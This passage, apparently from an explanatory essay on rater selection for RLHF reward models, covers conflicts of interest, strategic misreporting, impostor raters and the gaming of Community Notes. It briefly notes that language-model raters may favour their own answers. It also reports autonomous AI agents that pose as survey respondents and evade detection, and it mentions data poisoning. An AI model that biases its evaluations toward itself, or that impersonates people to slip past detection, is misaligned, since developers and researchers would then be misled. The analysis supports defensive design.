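| What does this experience not teach them? | How often other people use the same words harmlessly | Effects on air quality, accidents and other businesses |
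| What do they stand to gain? | Less abuse | More income |

Targets of abuse and car park owners both have a stake in the outcome, but targets have more reason to rate accurately. They benefit when a filter catches real abuse, gain little when it removes harmless messages, and may lose if it removes their own, as can happen to people who write in African American English. Their stake could still make them too quick to call a message abusive, since that mistake mostly harms other people. Car park owners gain from any answer that favours cars, accurate or not, so there is more reason to correct for their stake.

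Developers also shouldn't assume that every member of a targeted group has the relevant knowledge. Asking raters whether they have received a particular kind of abuse would be more informative than inferring it from their identity.

The opposing principle is that no one should judge their own case. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) quotes two arguments for it from Thomas Hobbes. The first is that people presumably act for their own benefit, so an interested judge is likely to be biased. The second is that letting one party judge the case would give them an advantage over the other, even if they were perfectly fair.

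Vermeule nevertheless calls the principle a misleading half-truth, because legal systems often depart from it for good reasons. Many legislatures set their members' salaries, and American judges rule on requests to remove them from a case. Sometimes no impartial judge exists, or insisting on one would sacrifice too much expertise or independence. Vermeule therefore asks whether a conflict is avoidable and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

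Few residents are impartial about car-free streets. Drivers, shopkeepers and people who live on the affected streets all stand to gain or lose. Raters from another city would have less at stake but would also know less about the streets in question. A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by separating testimony from the decision. For example, targets of abuse could explain what a message means and how much harm it does, while a broader group decides how harmful a message must be before a platform removes it.

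### Excluding, discounting and balancing

Raters on both sides may have a stake in the outcome. Suppose that 10 of the 30 supporters in the car-free example own cafés and expect more customers if the streets go car-free, and that all 10 chose B. Of the other 20 supporters, 6 chose A. As before, all 20 car park owners chose A, as did 36 of the other 50 opponents. The table shows A's share of the vote under different treatments of the interested raters.

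| Treatment | Share for A |
|---|---|
| Count everyone equally | 62% |
| Exclude the car park owners | 52.5% |
| Exclude the car park owners and the café owners | 60% |
| Count each car park or café owner as 0.61 of a vote | 61% |
| Give the two groups of owners equal total weight | 57% |
| Correct each group of owners to match other raters with the same stance | 59% |

Exclusion is the easiest treatment to apply, but it can introduce bias. If a developer considered only conflicts involving car parks, exclusion would cut A's share by 9.5 percentage points. Excluding the café owners as well would restore most of the loss. Exclusion also removes people whose judgement is sound. Sah and Feiler (2020) observe in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* that much earlier research failed to distinguish having a conflict of interest from giving biased advice.

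Discounting keeps interested raters but gives them less weight. The figure of 0.61 in the table comes from Barrios and colleagues, who estimate that readers value a paper with a conflict 39% less than an identical one without. Trust fell by only 28% when readers learned of a conflict, but they had probably suspected some conflicts from the start. Suppose a paper without a conflict is worth 1, one with a conflict is worth 1 − d, and readers expect a share π of papers to have one. Before any disclosure, a paper is worth 1 − πd on average, so the fall in trust is

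1 − (1 − d) / (1 − πd)

Barrios and colleagues found potential conflicts in 39% of papers in a leading economics journal. Setting π to this share and the fall in trust to 0.28 gives a d of about 0.39, which matches their estimate from a fuller model.

A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by only 44%. Trust fell by 52% when a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper. For raters, this suggests asking both how much they stand to gain and whether an interested party, such as an employer, can see or influence their ratings.

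These figures measure how much people distrust conflicts of interest, which may differ from how much conflicts distort judgement. Barrios and colleagues also reviewed evidence from medicine, where studies with industry sponsors were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results that favoured the sponsor. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials than in observational studies, which leave researchers more choices. Raters comparing two chatbot answers also rely heavily on judgement, so their interests could have a large effect.

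A single discount also ignores which way a rater voted. On a question of accuracy, a car park owner's vote for B should count for more than other votes, not 0.61 as much, because it goes against the owner's interest. Votes against a rater's stance counted for more in the earlier correction for the same reason.

Balancing responds to Hobbes's second argument, quoted by Vermeule, that if one party may judge, the other should be able to as well. Balancing lets both sides contribute what they know and doesn't require an estimate of how biased anyone is. But the developer has to find people with opposing interests of similar strength, and balancing can't correct for interests that both sides share. For example, car park and café owners might all prefer an answer that promises more visitors, even if residents want fewer.

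Experiments on advice suggest that people find it hard to balance opposing sources. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report that people relied less on a biased adviser when they also heard from an unbiased one. This happened only if the experimenters identified both advisers' incentives, the biased advice was obviously biased, and people received both advisers' advice at once. A program that combines ratings can apply the intended weights exactly, so this difficulty mainly affects panels in which raters hear one another's arguments.

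### Estimating a bias term for each rater

A statistical model can estimate the direction and size of each rater's bias from their ratings. Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, collected eight judgements on each of about 2,000 sentences from American news articles. The 398 raters said whether each sentence agreed, disagreed or was neutral towards the view that global warming is a serious concern. The model gives each judgement a score:

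η<sub>ij</sub> = q<sub>i</sub> + w<sub>j</sub>

Here q<sub>i</sub> is the stance of sentence i and w<sub>j</sub> is the bias of rater j. Higher scores make "agree" more likely and "disagree" less likely. The model predicts each rater's bias partly from their characteristics X<sub>j</sub>, such as party, age and gender:

w<sub>j</sub> ~ Normal(β · X<sub>j</sub>, σ²)

The coefficients β show how much each characteristic shifts the bias, while σ² allows for differences between people with the same characteristics. A developer could add a declared interest to X<sub>j</sub> as another characteristic.

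For a typical sentence, Republicans were slightly more likely than other raters to choose "agree" (about 1.05 times as likely). Republicans are on average more sceptical about global warming, yet they were more likely to read a sentence as expressing concern about it. Luo and colleagues had expected this because they thought sceptics would see such sentences as exaggerating the threat. A developer who assumed that raters always see their own views in a text would have corrected the ratings in the wrong direction.

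These biases have no natural zero. Adding 1 to every sentence's stance and subtracting 1 from every rater's bias leaves all the scores unchanged, so the ratings can't show which version is right. Luo and colleagues used a second model to produce their final labels, and it resolves the ambiguity by centring raters' biases on zero. For each label k, its score is

v<sub>j</sub> × q<sub>ik</sub> + (1 − v<sub>j</sub>) × w<sub>jk</sub>

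where v<sub>j</sub>, between 0 and 1, measures how closely rater j attends to the sentence instead of following their own bias. The result estimates how a typical rater in the pool would label the sentence. In this pool, 46% of raters were Democrats and 21% were Republicans, so a pool with a different political balance could have had a different "typical" rater. The choice of model made little difference here. Its labels matched those of an older method, which assumes that raters either identify the true label or choose at random, for about 97% of sentences.

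The choice of reference group matters much more when groups disagree strongly. All 20 car park owners in the example chose A. The table shows how biased they appear when a developer compares them with each reference group, and A's overall share if the developer replaces their votes with that group's average.

| Reference group | Share of the group choosing A | Owners' estimated bias towards A | Corrected share for A |
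|---|---|---|---|
| The other 50 opponents | 72% | 28 points | 56% |
| All 80 other raters | 52.5% | 47.5 points | 52.5% |
| The 30 supporters | 20% | 80 points | 46% |

B wins when supporters are the reference group, and A wins with either of the others. Comparing the owners with everyone else gives the same result as excluding the owners, so exclusion also relies on an unstated reference group.

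Comparing owners with other opponents seems most reasonable because it holds stance constant, but the remaining 28 points may not all be bias. Owners may know something about parking that other opponents don't, or people who expected cars to stay may have been more likely to buy car parks. Questions with known answers would help separate knowledge from bias. Comparing the same people's ratings before and after they acquired a stake would help distinguish the effect of ownership from the views that led them to buy.

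The developer would also need more than one question. If a group always chooses A, its estimated bias is infinite on the logarithmic scale that reward models use, unless the model pulls extreme estimates towards an average.

Bias terms could also be useful for AI raters. A language model may rate its own answers, or those of related models, more highly than they deserve. The model has no income to protect, so the usual definition of a conflict of interest fits it poorly, but a company that uses its own model to evaluate its chatbot does have a conflict. To estimate a model's self-preference, a developer could have people and several AI raters judge the same answers, then check whether each AI rater favours its own answers more than the people do. Any bias among the people, such as a liking for long answers, would affect the estimate.

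### How disclosure affects advice

Developers usually learn about raters' interests by asking raters to declare them, and declaring an interest may change how people judge. The best-known evidence comes from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw the jars only briefly, read an adviser's suggestion and made their own estimates.

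Estimators always earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more if their estimator was accurate, while others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. The estimators learned about this conflict in one version of the experiment but not in another. Advisers also made private estimates, which earned them money for accuracy. The dissertation gives these averages for jars whose true average value was $18.16:

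| Measure | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers exaggerated. Estimators became more sceptical, but not by enough to offset this. The average suggestion rose by $4.00, while the average distance between the suggestion and the estimator's guess rose by only about $2.50. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and that some may have felt it was fairer to mislead people who had been warned.

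Measured against the true values, advisers with an undisclosed conflict were about as far off as advisers without one. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so advisers without a conflict were $1.68 too low on average, while those with an undisclosed conflict were $2.00 too high. The same tendency explains why estimators who knew about the conflict were almost exactly right on average but had the largest errors. Their guesses were more spread out, and the high and low ones cancelled each other.

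*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a later experiment that largely avoided this problem by using house prices, which students judged more accurately. The experiment had 261 participants. On average, advisers suggested about $204,000 without a conflict, $236,000 with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. Estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict. In a direct replication in 2019, Sah also found that disclosure made advisers more biased, but found little or no effect on estimators. When Sah combined the two studies, however, estimators still earned less under disclosure.

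Other experiments had different results. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* found that advisers didn't expect listeners to react strongly to disclosure, and didn't consider deception more acceptable after it. In some other studies, disclosure reduced bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those studies made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Some advisers, for example, knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so any advice outside it was plainly a lie. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the distinction is relevant to raters because someone who prefers one chatbot answer to another can nearly always give a plausible reason, which would make their bias hard to prove.

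Disclosure can also put pressure on the people who hear it. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which advisers gained if people chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers recommended that lottery, 52% of people followed the advice if the adviser's interest was not disclosed and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it, although they trusted the advice less after disclosure. Many felt uncomfortable about depriving the adviser of a reward. In a related experiment, 84% followed the advice when advisers disclosed the conflict themselves, compared with 52% when a third party disclosed it.

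People may even take a declared bias as a sign of expertise. In another experiment that Sah describes, men watched a video of a surgeon discussing treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to a bias towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when the surgeon did not. A car park owner who declares an interest to fellow raters might likewise gain influence over them.

Raters who work alone can't put this kind of pressure on anyone, and a program can discount their ratings without awkwardness. The greater risk is that they will exaggerate, as the advisers did. They can do this on a scale that records the strength of a preference, but not when choosing between two answers. Developers could reduce the risk by asking about interests only after raters have finished, though raters who return for more work would then expect the question.

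Another option is to let people avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money and concludes that disclosure can help when advisers can avoid conflicts of interest. Raters could skip any question in which they have a stake, without saying what the stake is. This would protect their privacy, but the developer would lose their knowledge along with their bias, and wouldn't know whether more people on one side of the question had skipped it than on the other.

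## False declarations and strategic ratings

A car park owner who wants answer A (keep cars) to win can lie about their ratings, for example by exaggerating their dislike of a compromise, or about themselves, for example by claiming to support car-free streets. False ratings can distort any aggregate, but lies about oneself only become a risk when developers use rater metadata, because a pooled reward model ignores who the raters are.

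### Why pooling rewards exaggeration

Raters can't gain by lying when they compare only two answers, because a false vote helps the answer they like less, but they can when there are three or more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a long-established voting rule, when it receives everyone's comparisons but not the facts that explain them, such as who each rater is. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

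The reason is that when training has reduced the penalty as far as it can, the model's predicted number of wins for each answer equals the actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so answers that won more comparisons must have higher scores. The result assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible model and the same number of comparisons for every pair of answers.

Suppose the traffic question has a third answer, C, which recommends closing the centre to cars only at weekends. As before, 62 of 100 raters prefer A to B (go car-free). Of these, 45 rank the answers A, C, B and 17 rank them C, A, B. The other 38 rank them B, C, A. If everyone is honest, C wins. But the 45 raters who rank A first can lower C's count by falsely saying they prefer B to C.

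| Raters who lie | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Borda count of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5% | 38% | 58.5% | C |
| 20 | 53.5% | 48% | 48.5% | A |
| 45 | 53.5% | 60.5% | 36% | B |

The lie does not hurt A, because it concerns only B and C. Raters who tell it get their favourite answer if 20 of them do so, but their least favourite if all 45 do. Whether exaggerating helps a rater therefore depends on how many others exaggerate.

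People with strong feelings have a further reason to exaggerate, because a comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The few who need a grant care much more, but their comparisons count no more than anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

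### What one strategic rater can do

An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by rating untruthfully. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define this for RLHF. Let J<sub>i</sub> be how good the trained model is by rater i's true preferences. The rule is strategyproof if, for every rater and whatever the others report,

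expected J<sub>i</sub> when rater i is honest ≥ expected J<sub>i</sub> when rater i misreports

In one model, each rater values an answer by adding up its feature scores, each multiplied by a personal weight, and the developer wants the highest average value across raters. One example has two raters and two features, which could be clean air and convenience for drivers. The first rater cares only about convenience and the second only about clean air. One answer scores 0.5 on both features, while the other scores 0.75 on convenience and 0 on clean air. With honest ratings, the balanced answer wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike clean air as much as they like convenience, the balanced answer's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the other answer wins, which raises the first rater's actual benefit from 0.5 to 0.75.

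The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which protects whichever rater or group appears worst off. Suppose the second rater cares equally about both features. If both raters are honest, the balanced answer gives each of them 0.5 and wins. If the first rater pretends to dislike clean air, the balanced answer appears to give that rater nothing, so the algorithm switches to the other answer. Every rater therefore has a reason to appear worse off than they are.

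Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one lying rater can, in theory, do enormous damage when a method estimates each rater's weights separately and maximises a cautious estimate of their sum. For example, nine raters might each give accuracy a weight of 1, while a tenth cares only about answers that mention cycling, and only slightly. The tenth claims a weight of just over 9 for bullet points, which matter to nobody. An inaccurate answer with bullet points and a mention of cycling then beats an accurate answer with neither. The liar gains slightly, while the other nine lose all the value they would have got from the accurate answer.

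This example depends on letting one person claim a preference as strong as those of all the others combined. A pooled model is less vulnerable because, if 100 raters compare the same answers, one of them can move each share by only one percentage point.

### Why no rule is fully safe

Kleine Buening and colleagues then use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s to show that, in general, no method can remove the incentive to lie without sacrificing quality. According to this theorem, if a voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates and voters can rank them in any order, the rule is strategyproof only if a single voter always decides the result.

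The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem:

1. Each candidate becomes a possible answer to one prompt, and each voter becomes a rater.
2. A rater values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at almost 1, and all the others at almost 0.
3. If the training method is strategyproof, a voting rule that elects whichever answer the method chooses is strategyproof too.
4. By the theorem, the method must therefore either obey one rater or never choose more than two of the answers.

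Both possibilities can produce very bad results. Suppose the method always chooses the favourite answer of one of the k raters. If everyone else ranks that answer last, and their shared favourite is that rater's second choice, the chosen answer has a total value of about 1, while the rejected one would have had almost k. If the method can only ever choose one of two answers, both might be nearly worthless to everyone. Choosing at random among such methods doesn't avoid the problem, so no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total, or 1% with 100 raters.

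The bound applies to the worst possible set of preferences, so it doesn't predict typical performance. Letting a randomly chosen rater decide is always strategyproof. On the original question, with only A and B, this method would give an average of 53 out of 100 raters the answer they chose, compared with 62 under majority rule. This loss shrinks as more raters agree.

The theorem also doesn't show that raters lie. To benefit from lying, a rater has to care about the finished model, know roughly how the developer combines ratings, and guess what others will report. A contractor judging a random sample of prompts on many subjects seldom meets these conditions. A car park owner rating answers about local traffic might meet them, and so might an organised group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems in learning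 from preferences. Submitting false ratings to sabotage a model is known as data poisoning, and defending against it requires security measures as well as better aggregation rules.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method replaces the average with a median. If five raters give a feature weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the average is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the last rater claims 300 instead of 3, the average rises to 60 but the median stays at 1. That rater can move the median only by claiming a weight below 1, which lowers the median further from the rater's true weight of 3.

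The method estimates each rater's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. The method is called pessimistic because of this caution about estimation errors.

Its guarantees require the strong assumption that the model can set each feature independently. A chatbot could then maximise every feature with a positive median and minimise every feature with a negative one, so a lie about one feature couldn't affect another. But real answers involve trade-offs. For example, a traffic plan can't maximise both clean air and room for cars, and an answer can't be both as short and as detailed as possible.

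Under this assumption, a rater can gain from lying by at most a constant times

κ × √(d/n)

ignoring logarithmic terms. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the possible models poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. If raters are honest, the loss in average value is at most about

constant × √(d/k) + constant × κ\* × k × √(d/n)

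where κ\* measures how well the comparisons cover the best model. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term constant, a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each. With at most 50 ratings per person, as in PRISM, this guarantee would mean little for a large pool.

The first term also relies on the median being close to the average, as it is in a symmetric population. If 70% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 30% give it a weight of 5, the average is 0.8 but the median is −1, and recruiting more raters won't reduce the difference. Using the median stops people from exaggerating partly because it discards how strongly they feel, so it would do little for the students who need Pell Grants.

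### How much a false declaration gains

Lying about oneself can be easier and more effective than rating dishonestly. When the developer weights the two sides of the car-free question equally, honest declarations produce a tie. Suppose 10 typical opponents declare themselves supporters but rate honestly, so 8 of them choose A. A still gets 80% among the remaining 60 opponents, but its share among declared supporters rises from 20% (6 of 30) to 35% (14 of 40). This raises A's average across the two groups from 50% to 57.5%.

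With the earlier settings for the last step of RLHF, that would make the chatbot recommend A about 95% of the time instead of half the time. In a separate reward model for supporters, the gap in favour of B would shrink from 1.39 to 0.62.

To see how the gain depends on the size of the group, suppose x impostors join m honest members. A's share is p among the impostors and q among the honest members, so its share in the combined group is

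(mq + xp) / (m + x) = q + (p − q) × x / (m + x)

If the group has a total weight of W, A's overall share rises by

W × (p − q) × x / (m + x)

The impostors' old group doesn't change this, because they were typical members and A's share there stays the same. With W = 0.5 and p − q = 0.6, ten impostors have these effects:

| Honest supporters | Impostors' share of declared supporters | Rise in A's share |
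|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 2.7 points |
| 30 | 25% | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 50% | 15 points |
| 2 | 83% | 25 points |

Small groups with large weights are therefore the easiest to hijack, and they are also the groups that reweighting is usually meant to help. If the group's weight is only 2%, impostors can raise A's share by at most 1.2 points. But they can still take over the group's own reward model or its seats on a jury.

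### False claims in paid surveys

People also misdescribe themselves to get paid work. Chandler and Paolacci (2017, *Lie for a Dime*) ran four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A substantial number of workers misrepresented characteristics such as demographics or product ownership to qualify. Some did so when told the requirements, and others after inferring them from an earlier rejection.

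When a study seeks a rare group, most participants can be impostors even if most applicants are honest. Suppose 2% of 1,000 applicants qualify and 5% of the rest falsely claim to. The study then admits 20 genuine members and 49 impostors, so impostors make up 71% of its participants.

In a randomised experiment, researchers offered some people payment only if they met a requirement about flu vaccination, and paid a control group regardless. Langkammer reports that, by comparing the groups' answers, the researchers estimated that between 10.5% and 22.8% of people falsely claimed to qualify. According to Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility*, offering more money didn't increase the lying, so lowering pay may not prevent it.

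Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe a study that sought people who had written more than 10 reviews on Yelp. Almost 900 people began it, but all except 33 left when asked for a screenshot as proof. Some of those who left may have qualified but not wanted to send one. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that many apparent bots were people in other countries posing as eligible participants, and that people buy and sell worker accounts on Facebook.

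Impostors who only want the fee have no reason to favour A. Their effect depends on how their views differ from those of the group they claim to belong to. If they are typical of the whole pool, they make the group look more like everyone else, which hides the differences the metadata were meant to reveal.

### AI-generated respondents

Language models make it easy to produce a consistent false identity. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an autonomous AI agent that completes surveys with coherent, plausible answers. It evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. The study does not establish how common such agents are.

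Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that this and related papers overstate the case and conflate distinct risks. One author works for Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, and another used to advise it. Their criticism is consistent with figures in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), which puts fully autonomous agents at no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. That study surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 others to their Prolific submissions. Relatively few submissions involved AI help, and a small number of workers produced most of those that did, but researchers routinely approved them.

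*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found, in surveys of 250 people, that language models helped with under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. It found no autonomous agents. Countermeasures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data.

A rater may state their age and politics truthfully but ask a chatbot which answer is better and submit its choice. The developer would then record the chatbot's judgement as the view of that rater's group. If raters from many groups rely on the same chatbot, their ratings will be more alike than their opinions.

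### Checking facts and hiding their use

A developer can verify some facts. A company register may show who owns a car park, and an identity document shows a person's age. Video checks can help exclude AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test that 98% of Prolific respondents passed, compared with 17% of AI-agent runs, though this gap may narrow as agents improve. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person. Those agents could still be partly detected from their behaviour during the survey.

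Verification works better for demographics and conflicts of interest than for stated views, because no document can prove that someone supports, for example, car-free streets. It also requires raters to give up privacy.

Developers can instead remove the reason to lie by collecting metadata before raters know how their answers will affect the work they are offered. They could ask everyone the same broad questions at registration, lock the answers, and later invite people to particular tasks without stating the requirements. Chandler and Paolacci show why it is risky to let people see that they were rejected, since those who try again know what to change.

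Secrecy conflicts with other goals. Jury learning relies on publishing the composition of juries, which would let raters see which identity to claim. Asking people about their interests early could also lead them to exaggerate, as disclosure did in the experiments on advice. A developer can reduce both problems by asking these questions long before the rating task and publishing the weights only after collecting the ratings, although returning raters would learn the rule.

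### Paying for the truth

Some payment schemes reward honesty even when nobody can check the answers. Under the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. If raters predict on average that 70% will choose A and only 62% do, an answer of A scores ln(0.62/0.70), or −0.12, and an answer of B scores ln(0.38/0.30), or 0.24.

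The scheme relies on people's tendency to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so raters should expect their honest answer to be more common than the average prediction. Unlike a bonus for agreeing with another rater, it doesn't push people towards the majority. A developer could use it for declared stances as well as ratings. However, raters who coordinate can make a false answer more common than predicted, and a small bonus won't outweigh the income from a car park.

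Another approach is to charge people for the harm their reports do to others. In the example with two raters, the lie about clean air left the second rater 0.5 worse off. If the first rater had to pay that amount, their gain of 0.25 would become a loss of 0.25. Such payments require the developer to express the value of an answer in money. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, which is one reason they designed a method without them.

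### Inferring viewpoints from past ratings

A developer can also compare a rater's declaration with their ratings. Suppose raters have answered five earlier questions, and on each one 80% of supporters chose one answer and 80% of opponents chose the other. Suppose also that each rater's answers are independent. If the developer flags every declared supporter who gave the opponents' usual answer at least four times, it will catch about 7 of the 10 impostors and probably flag none of the 30 honest supporters. But an impostor who knows about the check can answer like a supporter on the earlier questions and lie only on the ones they care about. The check could also remove genuine supporters with unusual views.

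Community Notes, a fact-checking programme on the social network X, goes further and doesn't ask for declarations at all. Volunteers write short notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, a principle known as bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm when the network was still called Twitter. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n, from 0 to 1, as

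μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i<sub>u</sub> is the user's leniency, i<sub>n</sub> is the note's helpfulness, and f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> are the viewpoints of the user and the note. The product of the viewpoints is positive when both are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating. The algorithm estimates all these values from the ratings, with a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on μ, i<sub>u</sub> and i<sub>n</sub> as on the viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes high ratings to shared viewpoints as far as possible before attributing them to the note's helpfulness. X publishes notes whose helpfulness is at least 0.40.

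Suppose 90 users with a viewpoint of 0.5 all rate a note helpful and 10 users with a viewpoint of −0.5 all rate it not helpful. Another note gets 50 ratings from each side, and 70% of each side finds it helpful. With typical leniency and the 2022 penalties, the first note's helpfulness is about 0.32 and the second's is about 0.46. X would publish the second note, although a smaller share of its raters liked it.

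### How well Community Notes works

In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, all of whom worked at Twitter, people who saw notes the algorithm had selected were 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. In an earlier wave, the reduction was 41%, compared with 22% for notes that at least 84% of raters had found helpful. Republicans and Democrats both considered the algorithm's notes more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, by about 10 and 3 percentage points respectively. On Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts.

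The inferred viewpoints seem to reflect real political divisions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings and compared the viewpoints with data on ideology in 13 countries. They concluded that the algorithm captures polarisation but publishes too few notes on polarising subjects because it requires agreement across the divide. They found this pattern in notes about four recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Because of the agreement requirement, a true note may never appear if one side refuses to accept it.

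The algorithm also represents each person's viewpoint by a single number. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X does this to avoid overfitting (learning chance patterns in the data). Two people with the same politics can therefore count as being on the same side even if only one of them owns a car park.

### How people can game it

Inferring raters' views from their past ratings stops them from declaring false views, but they can still rate strategically to mislead the algorithm. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, showed that a group could use ratings to make its accounts appear to hold different views, then have those accounts support the same note. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median helpfulness could have been pushed over the publication threshold with fewer than 10 such ratings each. That few ratings could not have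 done this for any note the algorithm had already classed as not helpful. The analysis covered only the core formula, without X's other safeguards.

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's helpfulness score. The algorithm estimates users' viewpoints and then, in effect, fits a straight line to their ratings of the note, plotted against those viewpoints. The line's height at the neutral viewpoint determines the note's helpfulness score. If moderate users on one side rate a note helpful and an extreme user on the same side doesn't, the extreme user's rating makes the line steeper and can raise it at the neutral viewpoint. A user who honestly rates a note "not helpful" could therefore help it get published.

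A simpler tactic is to vote down notes that deserve publication. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the published algorithm on simulated ratings. When about 12% of raters consistently marked helpful notes as unhelpful, the algorithm published no helpful notes. It normally removes raters who often disagree with the provisional result, but by then the dishonest raters had changed that result. Even when every simulated rater was honest, the algorithm left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in the large tests.

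Columbia Journalism Review describes a real attempt at strategic rating, in which a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note lost its helpful status about a day later, though this doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change. Meta's Oversight Board warns that such systems depend on the assumption that raters are diverse, independent and acting in good faith, which coordinated networks can violate.

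In response to the study by Selvam and colleagues, X began recalculating scores using only ratings it had requested from contributors. If these scores differ too much from the ordinary ones, X doesn't publish the note. Manipulators then need many more accounts, because they can't choose which ones X asks. If X asked 1% of users about each note, they would need about 100 times as many. Another proposal, *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), gives more weight to raters whose ratings track a note's quality after accounting for viewpoint. It made simulated attacks less effective and needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy.

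Developers who assign comparisons to paid raters at random already have a safeguard that X had to add, because a rater can't choose to judge only answers about car parks. But inferring a rater's viewpoint requires a history of ratings. Until new raters have one, developers must rely on the views they declare or leave their viewpoints out of the calculation.

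## Whom the resulting reward model represents

Even if raters describe themselves truthfully and rate honestly, a developer can't say that a reward model is representative without specifying the reference population, the people whose preferences the model should reflect. A developer might choose its users, the citizens of a country, everyone its chatbot affects, or the whole world.

### Choosing a population

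On the car-free question, the choice of population can change which answer wins. The table applies the earlier voting rates to three hypothetical populations. All car park owners, 72% of other opponents and 20% of supporters choose answer A (keep cars).

| Reference population | Car park owners | Other opponents | Supporters | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's users in the city | 0% | 40% | 60% | 41% |
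| The city's residents | 1% | 54% | 45% | 49% |
| Everyone affected, including commuters | 1% | 69% | 30% | 57% |

Users are the easiest people to reach, but a resident who never opens the chatbot still has to live with any policy it helps promote. Citizens have established ways of making joint decisions, though commuters from outside the city have no vote there. Counting everyone affected seems fairer to commuters, but the developer has to work out who is affected, which may depend on which policy is adopted. Shopkeepers in the next town, for example, are affected only if drivers start going there instead.

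Developers who want a reward model to represent the whole world don't have to choose which countries to include, but India and China would make up about a third of the population, and few datasets could support a claim to represent everyone. Even PRISM has only about 20 participants per country on average.

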